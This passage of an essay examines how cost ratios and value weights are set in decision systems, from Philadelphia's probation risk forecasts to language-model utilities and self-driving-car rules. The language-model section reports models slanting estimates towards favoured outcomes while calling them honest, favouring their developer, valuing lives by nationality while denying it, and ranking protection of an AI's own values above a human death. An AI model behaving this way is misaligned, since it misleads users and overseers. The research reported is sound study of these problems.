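Officials in Philadelphia had to put a number on how bad each kind of error would be. In 2005 the city's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the people it supervised would commit murder, so that the department could give them more attention. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) built a model to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Only 322 of the 30,000 people in their training data were. A forecast that nobody would be charged would therefore have been about 99 percent accurate, but it would not have identified anyone who needed more attention.

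The researchers asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. Officials considered a miss very serious. False alarms troubled them less, since these mainly meant paying for extra supervision and services, which might be a good idea anyway. When pressed for a number, officials broadly agreed that a miss was about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

The finished model flagged 1,901 people, including 137 of the 322. It missed the other 185 and raised 1,764 false alarms, or 9.5 for every miss, which Berk and colleagues considered very close to the officials' ratio. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, flagged only two people and missed 321 of the 322. The team attributes the regression's failure to complicated patterns in the data that it couldn't capture. But the regression seems to have used the usual 50 percent threshold, which treats both errors as equally bad, so the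 difference in results probably reflects the officials' ratio as well as the method.

A cost ratio of 10 to 1 also doesn't require ten false alarms for every miss. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the model's errors total 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614. Flagging nobody would have given a total of 10 × 322 = 3,220. By the officials' own ratio, the model did worse than flagging nobody, even though this calculation favors the model by assuming that flagging someone prevents the crime. Under the threshold rule, the department should flag only people with at least a 9.1 percent chance of facing a charge, but only 7.2 percent of the people it flagged faced one. Officials might reply that a false alarm does very little harm if it brings someone useful services, but then their real ratio was higher than 10 to 1. Either way, the officials specified how much worse a miss is than a false alarm,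 and the researchers built a model that treated that number as the ratio of false alarms to misses.

The department later moved from murder to a wider group of serious crimes, including robbery, aggravated assault and sexual offences. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes three models that the department used in turn from 2009 to sort new cases into high, moderate and low risk. Officials again asked for a ratio of 10 to 1, but the resulting model rated far more people as high risk than the department could supervise. The threshold rule helps to explain why, because 9.7 percent of all cases in the third model's data led to a charge for a serious crime, so even a case of average risk would have been above the 9.1 percent threshold.

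After several attempts, the department arrived at about 2.6 false alarms per miss.

| | Murder model | Third serious-crime model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the training data | 30,000 | 119,935 |
| Cases that led to a charge | 322 | 11,580 |
| Flagged correctly | 137 | 7,112 |
| False alarms | 1,764 | 11,700 |
| Misses | 185 | 4,468 |
| False alarms per miss | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Share of flagged cases that led to a charge | 7% | 38% |

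Barnes and Hyatt describe 2.6 as the relative cost that officials placed on a miss. But it is hard to see that figure as a moral judgment, because the same officials started at 10 and changed their minds when they could handle only about 15 percent of cases as high risk. Given that limit, the department could have ranked cases by risk and taken the top 15 percent without stating a cost ratio. The department also counted a false alarm mainly as a waste of its own resources, and gave little attention to how closer supervision burdens the person under it.

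The ratio didn't guarantee the same balance of errors on new data. The third model missed 39 percent of the cases in its training data that led to a serious charge, but 65 percent of such cases from 2001, which the researchers hadn't used to build it.

### Why the ratio is hard to change afterwards

Both projects used a random forest, a method that grows hundreds of decision trees from random samples of past cases. Each tree splits its sample repeatedly, with questions such as whether the person is under 23, and gives each final group the forecast that fits most of its members. The forest's forecast is the majority vote of the trees. To build in the cost ratio, Berk and colleagues raised the share of people later charged with murder in each sample. These people then formed the majority in more of the final groups, so the trees forecast murder more often. No formula gives the exact share needed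 for a desired ratio, so the team found it by trial and error.

The ratio therefore affects the questions used in the trees as well as the final forecast. Officials could later require more or fewer votes before flagging someone, but the trees would still reflect the old ratio. To change it properly, the researchers have to grow a new forest, and Barnes and Hyatt warn other agencies that they must supply a ratio before the forest is built. The separability claim fails here because of how the builders chose to include the weight. They could instead have estimated each person's probability of facing a charge and let officials apply a threshold. Officials could then have halved the ratio from 10 to 5 by raising the threshold from 9.1 to 16.7 percent, with no retraining.

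Durham Constabulary in north-east England used the same method for its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast whether people in custody would reoffend within two years. Its developers also treated underestimating someone's risk as worse than overestimating it. But the forecasts helped officers decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution, and the programme was meant for people at moderate risk. Overestimating a suspect's risk could therefore deny them the chance to avoid a criminal record, a much greater harm than extra appointments with a probation officer. Philadelphia's ratio would have been wrong for Durham even if the two forecasts had been equally accurate.

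Philosophers have recently applied Rudner's argument to machine learning in general. Koray Karaca argued in 2021 that data alone don't determine which classification model a developer should build, so developers have to make social value judgments when they decide how heavily to weight each type of error in training. Developers who never think about these weights usually end up weighting the errors equally, as apparently happened with the Philadelphia regression.

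Setting a cost ratio also requires deciding what counts as an error. In Philadelphia, a forecast of serious crime counted as a false alarm if two years passed without a charge. But 45 percent of the 2001 cases that the third model rated high risk had led to a serious charge within eight years, so some forecasts counted as false alarms were followed by a serious charge after the two-year cutoff. The researchers counted charges instead of convictions, partly because witnesses to murders are often too frightened to testify. A forecast from the murder model could therefore count as correct even if a court later acquitted the person.

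Berk and colleagues also had to decide whether to use race as a predictor. They found that leaving it out of the murder model would increase forecasting error by 2 percent, and suggested that the citizens of Philadelphia might accept this in return for a more legitimate system. The ratio of 10 to 1 couldn't settle that question, because it weighed misses against false alarms and didn't include a weight for using a person's race to make predictions.

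## Whether language models have weights that can be set from outside

A regulator who wants the TUM planner to be more careful around cyclists can find the relevant number and change it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of parameters, which its developers adjust in training until it produces the text they want. Engineers call these parameters "weights" too, but none of them represents the importance of a cyclist. The model uses the same network to make trade-offs as it does to store its knowledge of grammar, traffic and medicine.

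To set a language model's value weights from outside, someone therefore has to infer the current weights from the model's choices, as researchers do with people in choice experiments, and then change them indirectly by retraining the model or giving it written instructions.

### Inferring weights from a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, in both orders, and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers:

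P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the curve that Noothigattu and colleagues used for people's answers. If two utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher utility about 84 percent of the time. No set of utilities could fit choices that often formed cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but in the largest models the chance of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1 percent.

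To find out how a model trades lives, the team asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Two groups are valued equally when their utilities are equal. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because e^2.3 is about 10. The team reports roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

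Even if the rate is right, a planner couldn't use it as a value weight, because the curve is logarithmic and each extra life adds less than the one before. An agent that maximised the average of this utility would choose to rescue 40 people for certain over an even chance of rescuing 10 or 100. An agent using a weighted sum would take the gamble, whatever weight it gave each life, because the gamble saves 55 people on average.

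Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and recorded how these simulated citizens voted. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the split of votes on each question. On questions left out of training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

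This shows that training can change the answers substantially, but the test was easy. Most of the new questions paired outcomes from training in new ways. The target was one model's impression of American opinion, since no real citizens took part. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the retrained model named its highest-ranked option only 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent. Even a supplier who had set this model's utilities perfectly would have had little control over most of its free-form answers.

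### How much the rates move

Mazeika and colleagues asked the model whether it would prefer that 600 people from one group are saved or 500 from another. The question is ambiguous because they did not state that the others would die. Rerunning the published code with GPT-4o and the original wording gave an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. Stating the deaths under each option reduced this to about 1.7.

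In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues varied the task instead of the wording. Five models had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and the ratio between two outcomes' utilities was typically 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none otherwise.

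Some of the larger swings may be artefacts. Trhlik and colleagues measure utilities from a zero point of "no change", and a ratio can change greatly when the utility in its denominator is close to zero. The median swing, a factor of 2.47, is less affected by this and is large enough to matter. It could raise a cyclist's weight from 1.2 to almost 3, past the 1.75 at which the car in the earlier example switches manoeuvres.

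People's answers also depend on how researchers ask, as the dispute over the Moral Machine's forced choices showed, so unstable answers don't prove that a model has no values. But the instability means a regulator can't measure a rate in one setting and rely on it in another.

The utilities may also affect nothing besides models' answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted further choices with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In one version of the prompt, winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without being shown which version of the prompt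 had produced them.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no stated prize | 40.5% |

The quality of the models' work could clearly vary, but offering a prize they had ranked highly did not reliably change it. This is reassuring for someone worried that models secretly pursue the goals these utilities describe. It matters less for a system that only has to choose between listed options, since the utilities predicted those choices well. The results may also differ for choices involving other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to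 predict the models' moves in the last round of strategic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

### Telling a model what errors cost

The most direct test of the separability claim is to give a model the weights in its instructions and see whether it uses them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. For each patient, the model gave a probability of disease and, separately, a decision to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The decision depended on how heavily the model weighted false alarms, misses and deferrals.

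The team estimated which costs best explained each model's decisions, then told the model to use particular costs and estimated the implied costs again. These usually moved in the right direction, but some stopped well short of the target, others overshot it, and a minority moved the wrong way.

Suppose a hospital tells a model that a missed diagnosis is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Leaving deferral aside, the threshold for diagnosing the disease is 9.1 percent, as in the Philadelphia example. If the model behaves as though the ratio were 4, its threshold is 20 percent, and it will send home a patient with a 15 percent chance of being ill. Asking the model would not reliably reveal this, because the value weights that models described in words matched only 24 to 60 percent of their decisions, whereas those inferred from their choices matched 61 to 82 percent.

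When Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability of disease, the models' decisions became much more consistent, but their implied values also changed, and they acted as if deferring had become worse. In the TUM planner, by contrast, a better estimate of a cyclist's risk does not change the weight given to the cyclist. The models in this experiment included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since overtaken these and may follow stated weights more closely, but a hospital would still have to check whether they do.

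One remedy is for the hospital to ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the value weights, so that anyone could again read and edit them. This works only if the model's own values don't affect the probability, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that they can affect a model's estimates. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards that side. In one run, an answer below 40 million would trigger the donation. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, revised its assumptions several times while describing its estimate as honest, and answered 36 million.

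The giraffe-spot example is artificial, and Betley and colleagues say many of the biases they found are small. But they found a similar bias in a more realistic task. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the company was OpenAI. A supplier who controls the weights but takes the probabilities from such a model still leaves part of the weighting to the model.

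### Moral Machine tests of models

Several teams have given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 scenarios each. For every configuration, Takemoto calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, and measured the distance, D, between the two sets. Larger models were closer to the human results:

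D ∝ S^(−0.10)

S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21 percent closer, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explains only half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

Takemoto treats a smaller distance from the human average as better moral judgment, which is questionable. That average includes a preference for saving people of high status, which most people reject when a survey lets them choose equal treatment. A model can therefore get closer to the human average by becoming more biased. The result is also little evidence about outside control, since a regulator couldn't use model size to raise the weight on legal crossing and leave the other weights alone.

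A single human average also hides differences between countries. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether models reproduce those differences. They turned the dilemmas into choices about whom a robot should help first, such as a child or a grandparent in distress, and gave them to four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Moral Machine users in the United States preferred saving the larger group much more strongly than users in Japan did, so a model that tracked local views should favour the larger group more strongly in the American version.

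Across 57,600 decisions, the models mostly failed to follow such differences, and did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in the Western languages. Often a model helped the larger group every time, whatever the country. Asking it to reason first sometimes made the match worse. The only method that helped fairly consistently was showing it contrasting examples from different cultures. Views about who should die may be a poor guide to whom a robot should help first, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a moral failure. But it suggests that naming the country in a prompt won't make a model adopt that country's weights.

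Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used training instead. They started from an economic theory in which a moral agent considers both its own payoff and what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the version that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed, a single number, κ, sets the balance:

u = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

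Here π(x, y) is the agent's payoff when it does *x* and the other player does *y*. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and cheating is worth 5 − 4κ, so the agent cooperates if κ is above one half. In the theory, κ is the sort of weight an outsider could set.

The team worked out the best moves in simple games for a selfish agent and for a moral one, and trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set. Although the training examples were all about games, the two copies also differed on self-driving cars. Both approved of cars that save the most lives, but the selfish copy was less willing to buy one if family members would ride in it, while the moral copy's willingness didn't change. When the copies had to set prices against a rival and the prompt stressed competition, the selfish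 copy charged the price theory predicts for competing firms, and the moral copy charged much less.

These results are encouraging for a supplier who wants to choose between two characters, but they don't show that training can set κ to 0.3 rather than 0.4. Changing κ would also require producing new examples and training another copy, so the finished model lacks the adjustable weight that the theory describes.

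### Policies, specifications and public input

Companies that write down values for their models mostly use words, not numbers. The approach closest to an adjustable planner is a policy that the model reads each time it runs. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a policy and a piece of content and decide whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum can ban posts about cheating, and a shopping site can screen for fake reviews. Either can change its policy and apply the new version the same day, without retraining the model.

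This meets the separability claim in form, but the model still has to interpret the policy, and that ability comes from training. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform a model that only reads the policy. The task is also easier than weighing harms. A forum's policy has to define cheating, but it doesn't have to specify how many false accusations are as bad as one missed cheat. The models in the medical tasks followed stated trade-offs of that kind unevenly.

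Chatbots and agents face too many situations for a policy to cover each one, so their developers also write a general document and train the model to follow it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The other four build on faithfulness. OpenAI also sets firm limits that users can't override, which work like a priority rule. Within those limits, the company removed much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks that more capable models need judgment for cases that no instruction covers.

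That is a reasonable response to unforeseen cases, which any list of rules will eventually fail to cover, but it leaves no weights that an outsider can read. Suppose a user asks for help with a dangerous but legal sport. Human agency favours helping and harm minimisation favours caution, but a list of values can't settle how much risk is too much. The model has to decide, and outsiders can learn how it weighs the two values only from its behaviour over many such requests. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles, which might make that behaviour more predictable, but a legislature that wanted to shift the balance slightly would still have no number to change.

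The public can also help write this kind of document. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

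The votes determined which principles went into the constitution, but not how much each one counted. In Anthropic's original training method, a model compares two answers against a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the developers train on the results. A theme that appears in five principles therefore comes up five times as often as a theme that appears in one. Whoever merges or splits the public's statements sets weights, much like the analysts in Conitzer and colleagues' example who divided one harm into two.

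Later exercises changed the documents less. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about the Model Spec and revised some passages where respondents disagreed with it. Each company decided which suggestions to adopt.

### How far training carries over

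A document can shape a model's trade-offs only if training on it changes the model's behavior in situations that the training examples don't cover. Two Anthropic publications give different impressions of how often this happens.

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. After Kutasov and colleagues trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although advising someone is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

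Jack Lindsey is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), which says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from a team that studies model internals, not the result of one experiment. It is also more recent and covers both failed and successful attempts.

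The two accounts agree about narrow training, the kind a weight supplier would most likely ask for. A regulator that collected thousands of verdicts on particular crashes and had a company train a model on them might see excellent scores on similar crashes but little change elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training the model on the reasons for the verdicts would work better. But the model would then have to derive verdicts from those reasons, so the regulator would know less about which verdicts it would reach.

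Betley and colleagues' findings support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's reports describe recent Claude models as highly honest overall, but in tests they had not been trained on, the same models slanted their estimates without saying so. Mazeika and colleagues' retrained model might similarly agree with its simulated assembly on nine out of ten questions but revert to its old trade-offs when writing a school essay. Nobody has tested this, and a supplier would need to know the result before relying on the new weights.

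## Who should supply the weights

Vehicle planners and organ allocation scores, unlike language models, have value weights that a regulator could adjust, and someone needs the authority to set them. Car owners seem to have a natural claim to set the weights in their own vehicles, since they own the car and may be riding in it.

### Owners and the ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control in a self-driving car with three settings. "Altruistic" puts other people ahead of the passengers, "impartial" counts everyone equally, and "egoistic" puts the passengers first. Because a real car would have to act on probabilities, they also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. At position *x*, the passenger's life has weight *x* and another person's life has weight 1 − *x*.

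With the knob at 0.6, the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and driving on would kill the pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted risk would be 0.28 and the car would drive on, although it would still swerve at the impartial setting. In the earlier example of the two manoeuvres, the car takes A, the safer one for the cyclist, only if the owner sets the knob below about 0.36.

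The philosopher Jason Millar makes the main argument for letting owners choose. Millar calls technologies that carry out moral choices for people "moral proxies", and argues that designers should leave those choices to users where they reasonably can. Millar thinks an engineer who decides whether a passenger should die for a stranger is paternalistic, like a doctor who overrides a competent patient's wishes about treatment.

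The comparison with patients supports only the altruistic half of the knob. People may sacrifice themselves if they wish, so it is hard to object to an owner who travels alone and chooses the altruistic setting. But a patient's decision mainly affects the patient, whereas the egoistic setting moves danger onto people who had no say. With the knob at 0.95, the car would drive on and certainly kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10 percent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and expect each legal system to limit how selfish the setting can be. Such a limit would move the most important part of the choice from the owner to whoever sets the limit.

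### Why free choice could leave owners worse off

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that even selfish owners should want one mandatory setting, because personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but when everyone acts selfishly, they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

The table gives invented figures for one owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per million. The owner travels partly by car and partly on foot. A selfish setting lowers the owner's risk by 1, and other people's selfish settings raise it by 2.

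| | Everyone else chooses impartial | Everyone else chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| This owner chooses impartial | 4 | 6 |
| This owner chooses selfish | 3 | 5 |

The selfish setting is better for the owner in both columns. If every owner chooses it, everyone's risk is 5, while a mandatory impartial setting would reduce it to 4.

The exact figures aren't crucial, because an impartial car minimises total risk. If its estimates are accurate, a selfish setting can't reduce its owner's risk by more than it increases the total risk to everyone else. However, the argument assumes that people share the added risk fairly evenly. Someone who drives everywhere and hardly ever walks could be safer if all cars were selfish, and would then have no selfish reason to support the mandatory setting. A person who only cycles would want the mandatory setting simply because selfish cars never protect people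 who don't ride in them.

A defender of personal settings could propose charging owners for the risk they impose on others instead of banning selfish settings. Contissa and colleagues suggest higher insurance premiums for owners who choose them. In the table, the selfish setting spares its owner a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, worth $14.20 a year at the US government's value of a statistical life. A surcharge of $28.40, the value of the risk it adds for others, would persuade an owner who accepts that valuation to choose the impartial setting. An owner who values their own safety more highly could still pay the surcharge and keep endangering other people, who have not agreed to that price.

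*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. This will appeal to anyone who thinks nobody should program a car to select a victim, and it can work for a system that only brakes hard in its lane when a crash is near. But a car in ordinary traffic has to choose how much room to leave each nearby road user, and any rule for doing so gives the risks to them some relative weight, even if nobody wrote that weight down.

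### What people approve of and what they would buy

The best-known evidence about owners comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016), which reports six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved. In the second survey, only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

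Participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some alone and others with a companion such as a family member. Even those who imagined a family member rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The median share for the algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people was 50 both when they judged its morality and when they considered it for other people's cars, but 33 when they considered buying a car that used it.

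Participants didn't want the government to legally enforce the sacrifice either. In the fifth survey, average support for doing so was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying a safer technology.

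A law requiring impartial settings could increase deaths overall even if it deterred few buyers. Suppose automated cars with passenger-first settings would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and impartial settings would prevent another 10. The law would then lead to more deaths if it deterred more than about 1 percent of buyers.

It is much less certain that this would put them off. The surveys described crashes in which the car would definitely kill its passenger, but dealers would not describe cars to buyers in those terms. When Krügel and Uhl asked Germans to divide small risks, people who imagined themselves in the car still accepted extra risk for the sake of strangers. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warn that attitudes at the start of a public debate may not last. The surveys also assume that the passenger buys the car. A robotaxi belongs to a company, so the passenger has no knob to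 set, and the company has a commercial reason to favour its customers over people on the street.

### Manufacturers and expert regulators

The best argument for letting manufacturers decide is that they know how one change affects the rest of the system. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers arguing about how much of a car's training data should show unavoidable crashes. More such data might improve the car's behaviour in a crash but make it worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more crashes. People who want to save as many lives as possible might therefore agree to leave unavoidable crashes out of the data, even if the car then sometimes hits a larger group instead of a smaller one. An outsider who dictated the car's behaviour in each type of crash could make the roads more dangerous.

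This is a good reason to consult manufacturers, but they also have to sell cars, and Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push them towards protecting passengers. In 2016 a Mercedes manager appeared to say that the company's cars would do so, and Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, quotes one of the alarmed headlines that followed. Mercedes then denied having any such policy. Bad publicity may restrain a company, but only if outsiders can find out its settings.

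A regulator that employs experts could keep much of the technical knowledge without the sales target. But experts disagree about the values. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 specialists in automated vehicles. Of these, 33 had worked directly on developing the vehicles and three held posts in regulatory bodies. In one scenario, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in the car's path, and it must either hit the boulder and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to see whether the experts would change their minds.

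Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, and ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most. Thirteen kept their original answers in both scenarios, eight changed both, and eleven wavered without settling on a new view. One would program the car to hit a pedestrian who was on the wrong side of the road. Another called the idea of jaywalking unethical, because it takes public space away from people. A participant considering whether to save a school bus also mentioned the company's public relations.

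The study can't show how common these views are among experts, because the team recruited participants partly through personal contacts and let the interviews vary. But expertise in vehicles doesn't settle how much a rule-breaker's life should count. The probation officials in Philadelphia were also experts, and they still gave a cost ratio that they later found unacceptable.

A supporter of expert regulators can answer that an agency doesn't act on its staff's private opinions, because it works within a statute, publishes its reasons and can lose in court. This is a strong reply, but it implies that the agency's authority depends on the legislature that wrote the statute.

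### What legislatures have decided so far

Legislatures can make rules that bind both owners and manufacturers, and voters can remove the legislators. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that only politics can settle the matter. They say a driver deciding how to balance safety against speed faces a moral question, "What shall I do?", while lawmakers deciding how all cars should balance them face a political one, "What shall we do?" They hold that each community chooses and ranks its own ends, and that good politics promotes those ends successfully.

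This explains why one person's moral views shouldn't determine how everyone's car drives. But if a community ranked speed above cyclists' lives and got fast, dangerous traffic, its policy would succeed by this standard. A cyclist would need another basis for objecting, such as a constitutional right.

Germany acted first, in 2016, when its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. According to Just Auto, the commission's fourteen members were philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, and they met over ten months. One of them was Christoph Lütge, who later helped design the planner that leaves its weights for others to set. In its 2017 report, the commission put human life ahead of animals and property. In unavoidable crashes, it prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.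 It also prohibited setting victims off against one another, although it thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It added that people who help create the risk of traffic must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. A self-driving car's accident-avoidance system must give the highest priority to human life, and if it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023) calls the act's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation" in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The act makes some weights equal, since a child and a pensioner must count the same. But it doesn't specify whether two lives outweigh one, or how much risk a car may impose to save time, so two TUM planners with very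 different weights on equality and total risk could both comply.

The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles go further. They also forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics, and they add that a car must not put the protection of people inside it above that of people outside. On a natural reading, this bans the egoistic half of the ethical knob but still allows a weight of 1, 2 or 10 for the cyclist.

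An expert group advising the European Commission discussed that remaining choice in 2020. It based its recommendations on eight principles, including personal autonomy, justice, solidarity and inclusive deliberation. It recommended that a car's behaviour follow from general principles for sharing out risk, rather than being prescribed for each dilemma. It also thought cars might have to be more cautious around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. That supports a weight above 1 for the cyclist, but the group didn't propose a figure.

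Britain has left more to ministers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to consult the industry, road users and safety groups, then write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, the government began gathering evidence on what the principles should contain. A car could meet that standard on average while making drivers much safer and cyclists less safe, so to protect cyclists the principles will also have to address how safety is distributed among road users.

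These laws reflect a weakness of legislatures, which are good at writing prohibitions but poor at setting numbers. Legislatures are also slow. Germany took five years to go from appointing its commission to passing the law. The usual remedy is for the legislature to set limits and an agency to choose figures within them, revising the figures as evidence comes in.

### Public opinion and political legitimacy

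The Moral Machine team gives a practical reason to listen to the public. According to Nyholm, they argue that even a solution that all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use self-driving cars. The philosopher John Harris objects that society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. The team says only that policymakers should take account of public morality, so its position is closer to Harris's than it sounds.

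Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, has a deeper objection to treating survey results as an answer. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he compares disagreement about crashes to disagreement about abortion. Reasonable people hold different views on both, and a trolley case only has each person judge which view is right. They need politics to decide how to live under one rule while they continue to disagree.

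Suppose 60 percent of people in a survey want the cyclist to count the same as the passenger, and 40 percent want the cyclist to count double. The survey shows which view is more popular, but it doesn't give the 40 percent a reason to accept a car that uses the majority's weight, especially if many of them cycle. A legislature might adopt the same weight by the same margin, but the losing side would have had a chance to argue its case, could go to court if the rule violated its rights, and could campaign to change it. Himmelreich argues that legitimacy comes from this kind of process, whatever the majority thinks.

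Critics may reply that legislatures often represent the public poorly. Lobbyists have better access to legislators than cyclists do, and few voters choose a candidate based on a planner's settings. A good survey may represent the public more faithfully than a hurried committee vote, which makes surveys valuable evidence for legislators and a useful check on them. But a survey doesn't give a research team the authority to bind people who never agreed to take part, and the team's own choices, such as how to combine the answers, would also need to be authorized.

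### Citizens' assemblies and the people at risk

A citizens' assembly tries to combine the representativeness of a survey with the deliberation of a parliament. Ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Gilman argues in *Democratizing AI* that public participation makes decisions more legitimate because people trust processes they understand and can influence, but warns that badly designed participation can backfire.

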